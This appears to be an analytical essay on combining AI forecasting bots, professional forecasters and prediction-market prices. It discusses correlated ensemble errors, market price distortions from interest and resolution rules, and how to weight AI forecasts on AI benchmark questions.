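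The large team probably did badly because the weaker bots shared errors that averaging could not remove. Suppose a good bot typically misses by 10 points, a weak one by 20, and the correlation between any two bots' errors is 0.5. The average of ten good bots typically misses by 7.4 points. Adding 264 weak ones raises this to 13.9, which is worse than one good bot. The real bots probably shared many errors. Metaculus ran more than a third of the 173 bots in the spring tournament, and its bots used much the same short prompt and differed mainly in the language model or search tool.

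*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring results, the best bot alone scored −4.5, while teams of two to ten bots did better, at around −2. Accuracy began to fall beyond ten bots and levelled off at around fifty.

Selecting people made much less difference on Metaculus and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, probably because the bots differed more in quality than the people did and had longer records. Metaculus ranked the spring bots on about 200 questions that the professionals did not answer, so lucky guesses on the shared questions could not decide which bots made the team.

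The top ten bots had average scores between 13 and 19 on the tournament's main measure, each with an interval about 8.5 points wide, so 200 questions were too few to rank them. A record of that length is long enough to exclude weak forecasters but not to set separate weights for strong ones, so it is sensible to select a group and weight its members equally.

In the spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, but as a team the professionals led by only 1.25 points. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which may have made their errors more similar and averaging less effective at reducing them.

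### What distorts a market price

Market prices are usually good probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but those on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

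Market prices on long-dated questions can be distorted because a trade ties up money until the question resolves. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI has a 5% chance of passing some threshold within a year, but a contract that pays $1 if it does costs 8 cents. Betting against it costs 92 cents and pays back 95 cents on average, a return of 3.3%. A trader who can earn 4% in a bank has no reason to make that bet, so the price can stay at 8 cents. With a fee of two cents a contract, it could stay above 10 cents. This matters most for unlikely events, since the same interest rate would shift a price near 50 cents by only about two cents. A platform can largely remove the distortion by paying interest on open bets.

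Alur and colleagues ignore trading costs and treat the price as a probability, though they note that a real trader could not. This doesn't harm their regression, which measures only how well the price predicts outcomes. But a weight on the price estimated from markets lasting a few weeks may be too high for a market lasting a year.

Resolution rules can also distort forecasts taken from market prices, because a price is the chance that the question resolves yes, which may differ from the chance of the event a reader has in mind. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover few questions and that their resolution criteria keep surprising people. A hypothetical contract on a FrontierMath score above 60% by the end of 2026 shows how large the effect could be. A trader might have put the chance of such a score at 30% on the original problems and 95% on a corrected version,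 with a 25% chance that the organizers would accept a corrected version. The right price would then be 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 95%, or about 46%. Someone who read that price as a forecast for the original problems would be 16 points too high.

The only remedy is to read the rules. A forecaster who interprets the question differently from the traders should work out what price her view implies under their interpretation before averaging it with the market price.

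### Applying the weights to AI benchmarks

The weights of one-third and two-thirds are a poor guide to AI benchmark questions. The liquid markets all resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025, and the earliest forecasts dated from January of that year, so no forecast was made more than five months before its market resolved. The markets covered politics, economics and technology, including AI, but the regression gives one weight for all of them. A market needed only 5,000 traded contracts to count as liquid, worth at most a dollar each or $5,000 in total, and many benchmark questions would not meet even that threshold.

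A forecaster also could not estimate a separate weight for benchmarks. If disagreements and scores are like those on the liquid markets, the margin of error on the weight is about ±3/√n for n independent questions. With twenty resolved questions, the margin is ±0.67, which covers nearly every possible weight. A margin of ±0.1 requires about 900 questions.

Alur and colleagues estimated the strength of their final correction on a different set of questions and then applied it to ForecastBench, which gives some direct evidence of how well a fitted number works on other questions. The score was 0.1104, better than the 0.1140 without any correction but worse than the 0.1076 from the fixed theoretical factor. Their weights are also for a system built on a 2025 model. Newer AI forecasters should probably get more weight, unless traders use them too, because the price would then already reflect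 some of the information in their forecasts.

The AIA Forecaster answers only yes/no questions, so a forecaster predicting a benchmark score would have to ask it about several thresholds. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the bots beat the professionals on numeric questions and lost on the other types, but there were only 27 numeric questions.

For a thinly traded benchmark question, equal weights on the market price and a selected group of AI forecasts therefore seem a reasonable start. On the liquid markets, equal weights would have made the Brier score only about 0.001 worse than the best weights.

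A weighted average of two forecasts that are both too low will also be too low, and forecasts of AI progress have usually been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) puts the best AI systems level with top human forecasters. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this means the data don't show which are better. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, doubted a year earlier that AI systems were close to parity. But Good Judgment objects that many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a database.

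Matching superforecasters is also weak evidence that an AI forecaster will predict AI progress well. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had. Alexander says the best AI forecasters share this bias, and gives the Millennium Problem as an example. The evidence so far consists of striking misses rather than a scored set of AI questions, and Alexander says some experts doubt the problem is real.

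The regression could correct a shared bias if it included a constant. Suppose the AI forecasts and prices for a set of AI milestones both averaged 25%, and 40% of the milestones happened. The constant would add about 15 points to each combined forecast. But with only 20 resolved questions, the margin of error on that constant is about 20 points, so the true correction could be zero.
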